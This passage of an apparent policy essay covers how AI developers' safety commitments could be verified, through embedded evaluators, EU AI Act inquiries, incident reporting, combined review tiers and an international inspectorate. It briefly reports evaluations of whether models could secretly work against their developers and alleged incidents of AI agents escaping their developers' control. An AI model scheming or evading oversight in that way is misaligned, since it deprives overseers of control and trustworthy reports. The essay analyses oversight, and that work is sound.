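Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had offices, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Not seeing the architecture would make a compute ceiling harder to verify, because an outsider who doesn't know a model's size can't easily calculate how many operations its training used.

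On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators for narrower projects. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI says the assessors will see some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code and training data (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

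None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Critics have concentrated on OpenAI's control over which staff the assessors may interview, but the missing check is a more serious problem for verification. An evaluator could complete any of the projects perfectly without learning whether the company had broken a rule.

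#### Auditors and regulators

Six companies each promised in the White House accord of 29 September to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These were still promises in early December. Illinois will require audits by law, but only from 2028.

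The European Commission has gone further by using compulsory powers. In late August it asked leading developers for information about safety, security and outside evaluation, and asked more than 30 companies about their unpublished summaries of training data. It can fine a company for a false or misleading answer (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It is also building secure environments to run its own tests (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

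By early November the developers had replied and the Commission was still analysing their answers. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

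Her second point limits any system based on self-reporting, since even an honest company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that in one case OpenAI knew about an incident but had not filed a formal report. The law does not say clearly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If he is right, the public had heard about only a small share of these incidents.

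### Combining three kinds of review

A workable system would keep the comparison of laws and add two further reviews. Each would answer a question that the others can't.

| | Rule review | Effectiveness review | Firm-level verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the country written the limit into binding law and given an authority the power to enforce it? | Does the authority find breaches and get them corrected? | Did this developer keep to the limit? |
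| Reviewers | Officials from other countries | Officials and specialists with access to the authority's files | Inspectors and embedded evaluators |
| Main evidence | Laws, regulations and court decisions | Dated lists of open findings, inspection hours and exemptions | Chip counts, training records, model tests and staff reports |
| Timing | Whenever the limit or the law changes | Every year or two | Continuous for large developers |

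Each group of reviewers would also use the others' findings. If rule reviewers found that a country's law did not cover models for internal use, inspectors would know to look for such models first. If inspectors found an unlicensed training run, effectiveness reviewers would ask when the national authority learned of it and what it did next. If the authority had lacked the power to stop the run, the rule reviewers would have missed that and would have to lower the country's grade.

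Effectiveness reviewers should also choose a few developers at random and read the authority's complete files on them, because national averages would not reveal a concession to a single firm, such as the capital relief for Credit Suisse.

Several methods together are stronger than one, as long as they don't all rely on the same source. Suppose chip accounting, re-running and staff reports each have a 60% chance of exposing a certain breach. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

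1 − 0.4^3 = 94%.

If all three checks depend on records that the developer supplies, one good forgery might defeat them all, and the chance of that could be close to 60%. A chip count from the manufacturer therefore adds more evidence than a second document from the developer.

Governments could start parts of this system now. Rule reviews need only published laws. If its legislature has given it the power, a national authority can already open a reporting channel, register data centres and demand training records. Reliably measuring what chips are doing inside another country would have to come later.

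### Secrecy, cost, captured auditors and rival states

Developers object that inspectors could leak secrets worth billions of dollars. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a company can manage this risk when it trusts the people it admits. Anthropic's redactions leave the public without some of the evidence, but a second team bound by the same confidentiality could partly make up for this by reading the full version and saying whether it supports the findings. The Basel Committee's Review Team already examines assessors' calculations in a similar way. These arrangements would not help if the inspectors came from a rival government.

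The cost seems tolerable for the largest developers. If a training run cost $500 million, re-running 6% of it at the same price would cost $30 million. Finding skilled staff may be harder than finding the money. Embedding six evaluators at each of ten developers would require 60 people, while the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 last summer. Costs would also grow if governments had to lower the compute ceiling, because inspections would then cover more developers and smaller sites.

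The risk that evaluators become too friendly with AI developers is already visible, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. Anthropic directly pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment from developers, but it receives free use of their models and needs their permission to do its work. It still published critical reports in May and November, but other evaluators in its position may not, and a company may not invite a critical evaluator back. To reduce the risk, AI regulators could follow the IMF's advice to Switzerland and hire the evaluators themselves, paying them from a levy on developers and assigning them to companies.

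Distrust between rival states is the most difficult objection. China would have little reason to believe an American evaluator admitted by an American company, and the United States would have just as little reason to believe a Chinese evaluator admitted by a Chinese company. Each side would want evidence that it could collect or test for itself, such as satellite images, intelligence, visits by its own inspectors and measuring devices that both sides had examined. Baker and colleagues think developers could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers improve them substantially. For now, rivals could verify a limit on the size and number of large data centres with some confidence, but not a detailed rule about what a model may learn to do.

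### For and against a central inspectorate

Some researchers would give the inspections to a single international body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which countries would accept continuous on-site checks of how large groups of chips are used. A technical body would choose and update the methods, and could limit the connections between chips so that they could run existing models but not train large new ones. The draft compares the on-site checks with those at American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a government inspector is present.

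A central inspectorate could apply the same test everywhere, whereas a national regulator may be tempted to protect its country's leading company. It could also improve its methods without a new round of negotiations, which matters because the right threshold may change every year. The inspectorate could be small because so few sites can train a frontier model.

An organisation that had seen every developer's secrets would be an exceptional target for spies. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The "firewall" that Trager and colleagues proposed would avoid much of this danger, but only by relying on the home regulator. Governments may also refuse to let foreign officials stay permanently in data centres that do both military and civilian work.

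A central body could also miss hidden sites. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site the inspectors visited. Rivals could instead inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their treaty on medium-range missiles. That would avoid the need for a new organisation, but other countries would have to rely on what the rivals chose to tell them.

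The case for a central inspectorate is strongest where one breach would defeat the purpose of the limit and the main parties distrust each other. Even then, international inspectors would not need access to model weights to count chips, check seals and confirm that idle machines were off. Tests of models and safeguards require much closer knowledge of a company's systems, and national authorities could run them with evaluators the company had not chosen. A developer's foreign rivals would still have to take those results partly on trust.
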